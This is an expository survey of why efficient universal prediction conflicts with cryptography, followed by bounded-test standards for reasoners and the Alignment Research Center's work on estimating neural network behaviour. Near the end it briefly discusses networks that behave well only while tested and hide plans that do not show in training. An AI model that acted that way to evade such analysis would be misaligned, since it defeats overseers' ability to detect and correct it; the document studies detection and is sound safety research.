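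Limiting the agent's computation time would solve part of the problem, since a time-limited agent is an ordinary program and other programs can contain it. But two agents with the same limit cannot each finish simulating the other. They would have to form reasonable beliefs about a computation they could not complete, which they do not have to do if they have a reflective oracle.

Shannon's definition needed no comparable repair before Goldwasser and Micali adapted it to enemies with limited computing power. Like AIXI, it assumes a strict separation, in this case between the cipher machine and an enemy who sees only the ciphertext. Real machines also leak secrets through their timing and power use, but engineers can shield them better without changing the definition. An AI system that acts in the world can't be sealed off from it in the same way and still do its job.

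## Why efficient universal prediction and cryptography exclude each other, 1990 to 2026

The repaired versions of AIXI still rely on a universal predictor with unlimited computing power. An obvious way to bound it is to limit the sources to those a polynomial-time program can simulate, and to require the predictor to run in polynomial time too. Such a predictor cannot exist if one-way functions exist, and most of modern cryptography needs them.

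### A secret of 128 bits

Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits, and a predictor receives these bits one at a time. If the predictor has the generator's algorithm and unlimited computing power, it can list all 2^128 seeds and cross off those whose output doesn't match the bits so far. Each new bit eliminates about half of the remaining seeds. After roughly 128 bits, only the true seed is likely to be left, and the predictor can compute every later bit from it.

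Solomonoff's predictor can do this without being given the generator. If the generator's program is 2,000 bits long, the program and seed together have 2,128 bits, and Solomonoff's bound limits the total squared error to about 740.

An efficient predictor cannot do this if the generator is secure. If it guessed the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time, anyone could test whether a string came from the generator by checking whether the predictor did better than chance on it. No efficient test can tell a secure generator's output from coin tosses, so the predictor can do little better than give each bit even odds. Even odds give a squared error of 0.25 per bit, or 250,000 in total.

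The short description exists, but no efficient search finds it. *The program is still there* (2026) proves that if one-way functions exist, an efficient process can generate strings of ℓ² bits that each have a fast program of little more than ℓ bits, yet no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding a fast program even half as long as the string. For ℓ = 128, a program of little more than 128 bits would print 16,384 bits, and the search would fail to find even one of 8,192 bits. (The theorem holds only for large enough ℓ, so these numbers are an illustration.)

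*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) proves a similar result about betting. If one-way functions exist, there are sequences that fast programs can describe in 1% of their length. A gambler with unlimited computing power who bet on each bit at even odds could multiply the stake by about 2^(0.99n) in n bets. No efficient betting strategy could make the stake grow faster than about 2^(0.5n).

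### Running a random program for a limited time

Solomonoff suggested a time limit on the programs in his theory as early as 1964. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes the universal machine U print x within t steps. Levin's Kt has no fixed time limit and instead adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length.

The universal prior also has a time-bounded version. The time-bounded universal distribution Q^t(x) is the probability that U prints x when it runs for t steps on a program chosen by t coin tosses. A computer can calculate both K^t and Q^t by running every program of up to t bits for t steps, but this takes exponential time.

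Most of Solomonoff's argument still holds under the time limit. The coin flips produce any given s-bit program with probability 2^(−s), so if that program can simulate the source within the limit, a predictor that followed Q^t exactly would have a total log-loss at most about s bits higher than one that knew the source.

Drawing a random sample from Q^t is easy, because it takes only t coin tosses and t steps. But a predictor needs samples that begin with x, the bits it has already seen, and conditioning Q^t on x in this way can be very hard. The simplest method is to draw samples until one begins with x. This takes about 1/Q^t(x) attempts, where Q^t(x) is now the probability that a sample begins with x. For the generator, whose program and seed have 2,128 bits, that could be about 2^2128 attempts.

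### Running programs backwards

The computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin connected this difficulty with cryptography in a 1990 conference paper. In a task they called universal extrapolation, someone runs an efficient program on random coin tosses and reveals the beginning of its output, and a predictor must produce a continuation with the right probabilities. They indicated that this is possible for typical outputs of every efficient program exactly when one-way functions do not exist.

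One direction follows from the generator example, since one-way functions can be used to build pseudorandom generators. The other direction uses an easily computed function that maps a program's coin tosses to the first part of its output. If there are no one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can invert this function for typical outputs, finding coin tosses that would have produced the output seen so far. Running the program on those coin tosses then gives a continuation.

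The continuation must also have the right probabilities, so the algorithm has to choose almost at random among all the coin tosses that fit. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that if efficient algorithms can find an input that produces a given output for every candidate one-way function, they can also choose nearly at random among all such inputs.

Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, point out that the 1990 paper gave neither an exact theorem about universal prediction nor a proof. Its closest formal statement, about estimating Q^t(x) for typical strings, also came without a proof, and later researchers largely overlooked it. Hirahara and Nanashima supplied the missing definitions and proofs.

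### The difficulty of measuring compressibility

Cryptographers had many candidates for one-way functions, but they wanted a natural problem that is hard exactly when one-way functions exist. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that computing K^t is such a problem. One-way functions exist if and only if, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough.

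This is a statement about typical strings. Nearly all strings are incompressible, so an algorithm that always answers "n bits" for a string of length n is almost always close. Whether cryptography exists therefore depends on how hard it is to handle the rare compressible strings.

To get a one-way function from the hardness of K^t, Liu and Pass used a function that takes a number ℓ and a string. It runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, then returns ℓ and the program's output x. Inverting the function means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints x within t steps. Anyone who could do that could try ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first ℓ that worked would be K^t(x).

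The other direction is harder to prove. A generator's outputs have low K^t, because the seed and the generator's program describe them, while truly random strings have high K^t. An algorithm that computed K^t for every string would therefore break every generator. But an algorithm that is right on nearly all strings could still fail on all of the generator's outputs, because they are a tiny fraction of strings. Liu and Pass solved this by building a generator that lengthens its seed by only a few bits and preserves almost all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that a nearly perfect algorithm must be right about some of them.

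### Five possible worlds

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds that were consistent with what complexity theorists could prove. They differ in how hard it is to solve NP problems, whose proposed answers an efficient program can check. If efficient programs can also solve all NP problems, then P = NP. The table adds what is known about universal prediction in each world.

| world | NP problems | one-way functions | efficient universal prediction |
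|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | all easy | none | for every efficient source |
| Heuristica | some hard, but typical cases easy | none | for every efficient source |
| Pessiland | some hard in typical cases | none | for typical efficient sources |
| Minicrypt | some hard in typical cases | exist, but no public-key encryption | impossible |
| Cryptomania | some hard in typical cases | exist, and so does public-key encryption | impossible |

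Impagliazzo gave Pessiland its name because it has hard problems but no cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima proved that many kinds of learning are possible there, so they suggested calling it "Learnabilica".

In one such task, which Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2006, Alice and Bob share a secret and exchange messages. Eve listens for a while and then tries to send a message that Alice cannot tell from one of Bob's. Naor and Rothblum showed that Eve can succeed if there are no one-way functions, but their Eve had to know which programs Alice and Bob were using. Hirahara and Nanashima removed this requirement. They also reduced the number of messages Eve has to hear from the order of s/(ε⁴δ²) to s/(ε²δ), where s is the length of the secret, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With ε and δ both set at 0.1, the number falls from a million messages per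 bit of secret to a thousand.

These guarantees cover typical sources, which here means sources that an efficient process chose at random. The 128-bit generator is one, because choosing it takes only 128 coin tosses. One-way functions therefore rule out even prediction that works only for typical sources.

For other sources, the running time can grow exponentially with a quantity called computational depth,

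cd^t(x) = −log₂ Q^t(x) − K(x).

A string is deep if it has a short program but no short program that produces it quickly. A random string has low depth because it has no short program, and a string of zeros has low depth because its short program is fast. One example of a deep string is a table showing which of the first million programs ever stop. The whole table can be worked out from the number of programs that stop, which takes 20 bits to write down, by running all the programs in parallel until that many have stopped. But this may take an astronomically long time.

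Efficient processes almost never produce deep strings. The probability that a process taking t steps produces a string deeper than k is at most about t/2^k. For a million steps and a depth of 60, that bound is about one in a trillion. A predictor that is slow only for deep sources is therefore fast for nearly every source that anyone could efficiently create, but it would still be slow for a deep source that occurred in nature.

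Good predictions are also not enough for good decisions. If a bit is 1 with probability 2/3, a predictor that samples from the right distribution matches it only 5/9 of the time, whereas always guessing 1 succeeds 2/3 of the time. Drawing many samples and guessing the majority value solves the problem in this case. But Hirahara and Nanashima point out that Hutter's universal agent must solve optimization problems, which may remain hard in Pessiland. Even a world without cryptography might therefore have an efficient Solomonoff predictor but no efficient AIXI.

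### An algorithm for every efficient source

Solomonoff's theorem covers every computable source. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) proves an efficient counterpart that covers every efficient source, but it needs a stronger assumption than the absence of one-way functions. The proof assumes that an efficient randomized algorithm can find a number between K(x) and K^t(x) + O(log n) for every string x of length n and every time limit t.

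This assumption is about every string, but it holds if and only if an efficient algorithm can calculate K^t for most strings and reports failure on the rest, never giving a wrong answer. If one-way functions don't exist, Liu and Pass's theorem gives only an algorithm that is usually right but may be wrong without warning. Nobody knew whether the two kinds of algorithm always exist together.

Liu and Pass illustrate the difference with logical formulas that impose 1,000n random conditions on n variables. Almost none of these formulas has a solution, so a program that always answers "no solution" is almost always right. When they wrote, nobody knew of an efficient program that was never wrong and only rarely failed to answer.

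Let s be the length of the source's program and t its running time. At a randomly chosen position in the sequence, the predictor must come within ε of the true probabilities for the next symbol, except with probability δ. Goldberg and colleagues explain in their October 2026 survey that conditioning Q^t on the whole past can take time exponential in the depth of that past. Some s-bit programs produce sequences whose depth is on the order of s, so for s = 1,000 the time might be about 2^1000.

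The algorithm avoids this by dividing the past into blocks and treating the completed blocks differently from the current one.

1. It gives all the completed blocks to the random programs as "advice", which they may read for free.
2. It keeps only those programs whose output begins with the part of the current block already seen, called the "context".
3. It predicts the next symbol from what these programs print next.

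The algorithm has to condition only on the context, so its running time depends on the depth of one block given the blocks before it. Under Hirahara and Nanashima's assumption, these depths add up to at most about the depth of the whole sequence, plus a multiple of log t for each block. With high probability, the depth of the whole sequence is at most of order s. If there are at least s/log t blocks, the average depth per block is then at most of order log t. The running time is exponential in depth, so for most blocks it is polynomial in t.

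Dividing the past into blocks also makes the predictions slightly worse, because the programs have to start afresh in each block. This adds a log-loss of order log t per block. If every symbol were its own block, the added loss could ruin every prediction, but long blocks spread it over many symbols.

Suppose that s is 1,000 bits, t is a billion steps (so log₂ t is about 30), and ε and δ are both 0.1. Ignoring constant factors, the argument calls for blocks of 30,000 symbols, which spreads the 30 extra bits so thinly that each symbol costs 0.001. About 33 blocks are enough, so the predictor needs a million symbols in all. In general it needs

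m = O(s/(ε²δ)) symbols.

Hirahara and Nanashima showed that even a predictor with unlimited computing power needs at least on the order of s/ε² + s/δ symbols, so for a fixed δ the algorithm needs as few symbols as possible, up to a constant factor.

However, this version takes time t^(O(1/δ)). If the constant in the exponent were 1, the example would take 10^90 steps. Another version by Hirahara and Nanashima takes time polynomial in all the parameters. It repeatedly merges neighbouring blocks that it can already handle, until only a fraction δ remains that it has never been able to handle. But its bound on the number of symbols grows as s/(ε⁶δ⁵) and with the square of the symbol length. Both versions are efficient in the theoretical sense but impractical.

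The generator shows where the argument fails if one-way functions exist. A fast program that can read all the earlier blocks cannot work out the seed from them, so it needs the seed's 128 bits again for every block, whereas an unlimited program would need them only once. The bits needed for the separate blocks can then add up to far more than the bits needed for the whole sequence, which the assumption had ruled out.

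### As good as any efficient predictor

Hirahara and Nanashima also proved, without any unproven assumption, that an efficient algorithm can predict the next bit of a source to any fixed accuracy exactly when the source is "prequentially compressible". To define this property, they divide a sequence from the source into short blocks and add up the number of bits a fast random program needs to produce each block given the earlier ones. The source is prequentially compressible if the average total exceeds the randomness in the source by only a small fraction of the sequence's length.

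The same work describes one family of algorithms that succeeds on every source where any efficient predictor succeeds. The current block is short enough that the algorithms can condition on it by trial and error. Like Levin's universal search, the family is optimal in theory, but a huge constant factor probably makes it far too slow in practice.

On the generator's output, neither this predictor nor any other efficient predictor does better than a coin toss. So it meets a useful standard in every one of Impagliazzo's worlds, but that standard compares it only with other efficient predictors, whereas Solomonoff's bound compares a predictor with the true distribution of the data.

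### Why language models are not a counterexample

Goldberg and colleagues list five learning abilities, ranging from universal extrapolation to doing slightly better than guessing for typical rules and typical inputs. Secure cryptography rules out all five. A one-way function can be used to build a family of rules, each with a secret key, whose labels look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. A learner that beat guessing on these labels would break the cipher.

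Efficient universal prediction may be infeasible even for quantum computers. They could factor large numbers, but *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) shows that they still could not feasibly perform universal prediction of quantum experiments if "one-way puzzles" exist. A quantum computer can efficiently generate such a puzzle with its answer, but cannot efficiently find the answer from the puzzle alone.

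Large language models predict text very well, and ciphers are still in use. Goldberg and colleagues see no contradiction, because the impossibility results concern learning methods guaranteed to work for every rule that a small circuit can compute, and nobody has shown that practical methods have this guarantee. Human text evidently contains much structure that efficient methods can find. A language model shown the output of a secure generator should predict its next bit no better than chance.

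### Learning labels when the inputs are unpredictable

A learner may not need to predict everything. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees an input in each of T rounds, guesses whether its label is 0 or 1, and is then told the correct label. An efficient process generates the inputs, which may depend on one another in complicated ways. The labels follow a rule fixed in advance, and the learner knows a class of rules that contains it. The learner has to predict the labels but not the inputs.

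For example, the inputs could be temperatures, each labelled 1 if it is above some unknown threshold and 0 otherwise. An adversary who knew the threshold could defeat the learner by always choosing a temperature between the highest one labelled 0 so far and the lowest one labelled 1. A process with a short description is more limited because it has no room for many of the threshold's digits.

Voitovych and colleagues measure a class of rules by its VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds, d is 1, because no threshold gives the lower of two temperatures a 1 and the higher one a 0.

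Their learner uses a simulator, from which it draws N complete sequences of inputs. Let D be the average extra log-loss, in bits, from using the simulator's probabilities in place of the true ones. Up to a constant factor, the expected regret, which is the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the class, is at most

d log T + dT/N + dD + D · T/log(1 + N/T).

The time-bounded universal distribution can serve as the simulator for every efficient process at once. D is then at most about the length of the shortest fast program for the process. The fraction of rounds in which the resulting algorithm makes a mistake shrinks to zero for every process within a given polynomial time limit and every rule in the class. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in T^d and the time limit if it has a subroutine that finds a rule to fit any given labels. It works even if one-way functions exist,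 because it only needs to sample from the universal distribution.

However, the guarantee is very weak for sequences of realistic length. For thresholds and a process with a 100-bit description, the last term of the bound falls to a tenth of the rounds only when log(1 + N/T) reaches 1,000, so the learner needs about 2^1000 samples per round. If N grows as T², the sequence has to be about 2^1000 rounds long. Voitovych and colleagues proved that this trade-off between samples and accuracy is essentially unavoidable.

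A simulator that can continue any given history gives much lower regret, of the order of √(dT(1 + D)). For the same process, that is about 10,000 mistakes in a million rounds, again ignoring constants. But continuing a history means conditioning on it, and Voitovych and colleagues note that this is hard for the universal distribution if one-way functions exist.

| rule and simulator | complete sequences only | continuations of a given history |
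|---|---|---|
| rule in the class, exact simulator | regret about d; time at least exponential in d | regret √(dT); polynomial time |
| rule in the class, approximate simulator | regret about d + dD; time at least exponential in T | regret √(dT(1 + D)); polynomial time |
| any rule, exact or approximate simulator | regret proportional to T | regret √(dT(1 + D)); polynomial time |

The table leaves out logarithmic factors. D is zero for an exact simulator. The polynomial times assume a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule in the class. In the last row, with complete sequences only, the learner can fail in a fixed fraction of rounds even for a class with d = 1.

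Restricting the processes can make continuations easy to sample. Voitovych and colleagues show this for linear systems, in which each state is a fixed matrix times the previous state, plus random noise. The learner doesn't need to know the matrix, and the method works even when early states influence later ones for a very long time.

### Whether one-way functions exist

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, efficient programs could invert every efficiently computable function. Whether P = NP was still an open question on 28 November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, warned that everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets would be at risk if AI solved it. That would be true only if the solution showed that P = NP and provided a practical algorithm.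 A proof that P ≠ NP would not create this risk, but it would not show that one-way functions exist either, since Heuristica and Pessiland, where P ≠ NP but there are no one-way functions, would remain possible.

AI systems have recently settled several related questions. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that complexity theorists had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. The proofs show that calculating a quantity called the permanent takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. They support the belief that hard problems exist, but do not show that any problem is hard in typical cases.

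A month earlier, both companies had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, according to the Ukrainian news report *ШІ лабораторії Frontier стверджують, що їхні моделі спростували гіпотезу експоненціального часу* (Сизов, 2026). Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had published the hypothesis in 1999. It holds that a standard NP problem takes exponential time in the worst case, and many results about the difficulty of computation relied on it. One-way functions only need to take more than polynomial time to invert, so they could still exist, but the refutation shows that a widely trusted hardness assumption can be false. As of 7 October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none with a title about one-way functions.

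Other findings concern particular ciphers. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys, an outdated size. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses they had found.

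A method for factoring numbers of one size does not show that factoring stays easy as the numbers grow, and an attack on a signature scheme may not involve factoring at all. Even an efficient factoring algorithm would leave other candidate one-way functions, such as those based on lattice problems.

Breaking a function that Levin constructed in 1985 would be enough to show that no one-way functions exist. The function treats the first few bits of its input as a program and runs that program on the rest. If any one-way function exists, some short program computes it, and a random n-bit input begins with that program with probability about 1/n, so Levin's function is hard to invert for at least that fraction of inputs. A weakness in RSA does not provide a way to invert Levin's function.

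### What a bounded predictor has to give up

Goldwasser and Micali considered only enemies with limited computing power, and could still protect every message an efficient sender might choose. The hardness assumption that makes this possible also rules out an efficient predictor with a guarantee for every efficient source. A bounded successor to Solomonoff induction therefore has to give up some of the original's generality.

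It could restrict the sources, for example to linear systems, or to programs short enough for a computer to try them all, such as the roughly two billion programs of up to 30 bits. It could restrict the task, as Voitovych and colleagues do by asking for labels instead of the next input. Or it could lower the standard of success by requiring the predictor only to match its efficient competitors, or to make no errors that an efficient test can detect.

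## Judging reasoners by what bounded tests can catch, 2016 to 2026

Semantic security requires only that no efficient attacker can extract information about a message from its ciphertext. Since 2016, researchers have set similar standards for predictors and reasoners. A predictor may be wrong, as long as no test with limited computing power can detect the error. Unlike efficient universal prediction, this standard doesn't conflict with cryptography, because a predictor that gives even odds on each bit of a secure pseudorandom generator's output makes no error that an efficient test could detect.

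### Forecasts that no test can refute

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the most direct version in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). A forecaster sees some information x, such as the morning sky, and gives a probability p(x) of rain. A test is a program A that receives x together with an outcome. The outcome is either what really happened, o*, or a simulated one, õ, which is "rain" with probability p(x). The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests, with tolerance ε, if every A in the class satisfies

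| Pr[A(x, o*) = 1] − Pr[A(x, õ) = 1] | ≤ ε.

This resembles the definition of a pseudorandom generator, with real weather in place of truly random bits.

Suppose half of all mornings are cloudy, and it rains on 60% of cloudy days and 20% of clear ones, or 40% of days overall. The class has two tests, and the tolerance is five percentage points. The "rain" test outputs 1 whenever it rains, and the "cloudy rain" test outputs 1 whenever it rains after a cloudy morning. A forecaster who says 40% every day passes the rain test but fails the cloudy rain test, which outputs 1 on 30% of real days but only 20% of simulated ones.

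The forecaster can also use the failure to correct the forecasts. The cloudy rain test checks for rain only on cloudy days, and the simulation had too little of it, so the forecaster raises the forecast for those days by five points and tries again.

| forecast on cloudy / clear mornings | rain test, real vs simulated | cloudy rain test, real vs simulated | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 40% | 40% vs 40% | 30% vs 20% | fails |
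| 45% / 40% | 40% vs 42.5% | 30% vs 22.5% | fails |
| 50% / 40% | 40% vs 45% | 30% vs 25% | passes |
| 60% / 20% | 40% vs 40% | 30% vs 30% | passes |

The forecaster can stop at 50% and 40%, although the forecast for clear mornings is double the true figure. Adding a test for rain on clear mornings would expose this error. A tolerance of one point would also expose it, because the forecasts would have to be within two points of 60% and four points of 20%.

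The corrections always end. Let δ(x) = A(x, rain) − A(x, no rain), the difference that rain makes to the test's output. When a test catches the forecaster by more than ε, moving p(x) by ε · δ(x) in the right direction lowers the average squared distance from the true probabilities by at least ε². A forecaster who starts at 50% everywhere has an average squared distance of at most ¼, so 1/(4ε²) corrections are always enough, however many tests the class contains. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the limit is 100 corrections.

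Most of the computation goes into finding a test that the forecasts fail. If the class is a list of a million quick tests, a computer can try each one on past data. But if the class contains all small programs, no efficient method works in general, assuming one-way functions exist. Suppose the weather followed a rule with a secret 128-bit key, so that it looked like coin tosses to anyone without the key. Forecasting 50% every day would pass every efficient test without the key built in. But one of the small programs has it built in, and to pass that test the forecaster would have to find the key.

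*Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, a later paper on how much data such forecasts require, calls this the "no-access" version of the definition because the tests cannot use the forecasts. In stronger versions, the tests can use the forecasts or even the forecaster's program. A test can then output 1 when the forecast was 70% and it rained, which catches a forecaster whose "70%" days are rainy only half the time. Requiring forecasts to pass such tests comes close to multicalibration, a requirement that researchers on algorithmic fairness had introduced in 2018. The agreement is some evidence that the definition is natural, though three of the four people who introduced multicalibration also helped define outcome indistinguishability.

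### Estimates of mathematical facts

A reasoner with limited computing power can also be uncertain about facts that are already settled, such as whether a large number is prime. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, treated the answer to a problem that is too hard to solve exactly as a random variable with an expected value. Let f(x) be the true answer to question x, written as 0 or 1. An efficient estimator P is optimal if every efficient rival Q satisfies

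E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + a margin that shrinks as the questions get larger.

In an example based on Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, an estimator is given a random number z that shares no factor with n and must estimate the probability that z is a square modulo n. For the half of these numbers with Jacobi symbol −1, the best estimate is 0. For the other half, no efficient estimator can do noticeably better than always answering ½, if recognising squares is as hard as cryptographers assume. These estimates give an average squared error of 1/8 over all z, whereas someone who knew the factors of n would make no errors.

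The arithmetic of correcting forecasts connects Kosoy's definition with outcome indistinguishability. If an efficient test could detect the direction in which the estimates err, correcting for that error would produce a better efficient estimator. Conversely, if another efficient estimator has lower error, the difference between its estimates and the original ones is such a test. Kosoy proved that optimal estimators exist for certain kinds of problem and that they behave in many ways like ordinary probabilities.

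In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) imagined a market in mathematical statements. On day n, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for each statement, and a share pays one dollar if the statement is true. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. Each trader's strategy must vary continuously with the prices, and a trader is efficient if its strategy for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n. A trader's holdings on a given day have one value for each way of assigning "true" and "false" to statements that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader who bought a share every day would gain 50 cents a day at no further risk once that statement was published as a theorem. The reasoner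 is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing list of traders, limits what each can lose, and searches for prices at which the group makes almost no money. If a program can efficiently generate an endless series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches one dollar, even if its proof won't appear for centuries. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches ten cents. But the criterion allows a trader any finite profit, so the reasoner can make serious mistakes for a very long time, and no computable function can bound how long it takes to recognise each theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

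### Structure that a bounded observer can find

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) applies a similar limit to the measurement of information. Shannon's measure and Kolmogorov's both assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and neither separates useful patterns from noise. The new measure considers only models that run within a time limit, and picks the one that minimizes

length of the model + expected log-loss on the data.

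The length of that model is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a bounded observer can learn. The remaining log-loss is the data's time-bounded entropy, which the observer has to treat as noise.

A million bits from a secure generator have a short description, but a bounded observer's best model of them is a fair coin. They therefore have almost no epiplexity and about a million bits of time-bounded entropy. The paper also gives practical ways to estimate epiplexity and reports that the estimates track how well models perform on later tasks. The estimates could help developers choose training data, but they do not measure whether the structure a model learns is safe.

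The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) uses the game-playing program AlphaZero as an example of the opposite case. The rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed determine everything about the trained network, so it has a short description. But anyone without the computing power to repeat the training needs a much longer description to use what the network learned. The Center, a research group led by Paul Christiano, hopes that these longer descriptions can explain how neural networks behave.

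### Estimating what a network will do

Developers usually estimate how often a neural network fails by running it on random inputs, which is impractical for very rare failures. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million, it would take about 10^18 samples to see it happen once. But if an analysis of the network showed that the conditions were independent, about three million samples would be enough to estimate their probabilities, which could then be multiplied to get the probability of the catastrophe.

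Mathematicians often presume that two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection, and then revise their estimate. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether a program could reliably reason this way, and called such a program a heuristic estimator. They left open whether one could accept every intuitively valid argument without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, much as no efficient test can predict the errors of Kosoy's estimators.

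The programme depends on the existence of an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this into a precise conjecture in 2025.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n input bits into 3n output bits without ever sending two inputs to the same output. Call a circuit surprising if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and in a random circuit each has about a 2^(−n) chance of producing such an output. The chance that none of them does is therefore about

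(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, this is about 10^(−445). Yet surprising circuits exist, such as one that flips every bit, so that zeros at the end become ones. This short description explains why the circuit is surprising.

According to the conjecture, there is an efficient program V that reads a circuit and a piece of advice, and then accepts or rejects. It must meet two conditions:

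- for every surprising circuit, V accepts some advice whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit;
- for 99% of random circuits, V accepts no advice at all.

Replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever an NP problem has no solution, there is a short proof of this. The Center's version is much weaker, because V may wrongly accept some circuits. An earlier attempt used circuits that always output 1, but V could have checked those without any explanation by trying a few random inputs. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. Researchers at the Center expect that nobody will be able to prove the conjecture from the standard axioms of mathematics, even if it is true.

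### Competing with random samples

In late 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set a more practical target, the matching sampling principle. Let M(c, x) be a network's output for a context c and a random input x. Given the network's weights and an explanation not much longer than they are, an estimator G should satisfy

average over c of (G(c) − E[M(c, x)])² ≤ ε² · average over c of Var[M(c, x)],

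where the expectation and the variance are over x. It should take no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs, which would give the same accuracy. The contexts are there because an explanation for a single average could simply state the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that the Center has not managed to define. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs, a simple argument predicts an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would suggest an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for those outputs would give 100/2^100, because nothing shows that the other inputs behave the same way. This makes sense for a system that might behave well only while being tested, though it would look perverse in ordinary statistics.

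The Center has met the target for several kinds of random problem. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple layered networks with random weights. They estimated statistics of each layer's activity from those of the previous layer, without running any inputs through the network. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers with n neurons each, the method needs time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, if the target error ε is small enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) describe similar methods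 for other problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

Random weights contain no learned structure, so these estimators need no explanation, but estimators for trained networks do. In June 2026 a researcher at the Alignment Research Center wrote that the center did not yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use an explanation, and that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".

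*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports the newest result, a setback for their attempt to replace the undefined word "mechanistic" with a formal property. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N with the number of samples N, so the sum of the errors over all N grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. They had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its errors have a finite sum. If so, researchers could have had AI systems search for estimators with that property.

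An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture, and Hilton and colleagues verified it with the proof checker Lean. The main conjecture is now very likely false, although a full disproof may need a hardness assumption. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues regard it as only slightly bad news for their programme, but it leaves the principle's most important word without a formal definition.

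### Explanations that nobody can find

Even if every network has an explanation, cryptography may prevent anyone from finding it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from running it. Analysing the finished weights of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless. The no-coincidence conjecture could still be true, because it claims only that suitable advice exists. The advice might describe the original program and how someone scrambled it.

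The Center therefore plans to watch a network during training and record each structure as it forms. In its "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, producing the explanation would take about as long as training the network. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network below 50%. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

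David Matolcsi argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that an explanation of limited length has to leave things out, and that a network's hidden plans may contribute nothing to its performance in training. The method would need a reason to include those plans while omitting many other irrelevant details. Someone who had returned to the Center replied in 2026 that it now had clearer answers to most of these questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

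### Comparison with semantic security

The table applies the five-part test from cryptography to the four standards. (Epiplexity has a stated time limit, but it measures data and does not set a standard for a reasoner to meet.)

| standard | bound | tolerated error | assumption | reduction | agreement with other definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outcome indistinguishability | any chosen class of tests | ε | none, for a short list of tests | a test that catches the forecasts improves them | multicalibration, optimal estimators |
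| optimal estimators | polynomial-time rivals | a shrinking margin | depends on the problem, such as recognising squares | a better rival provides a test | outcome indistinguishability |
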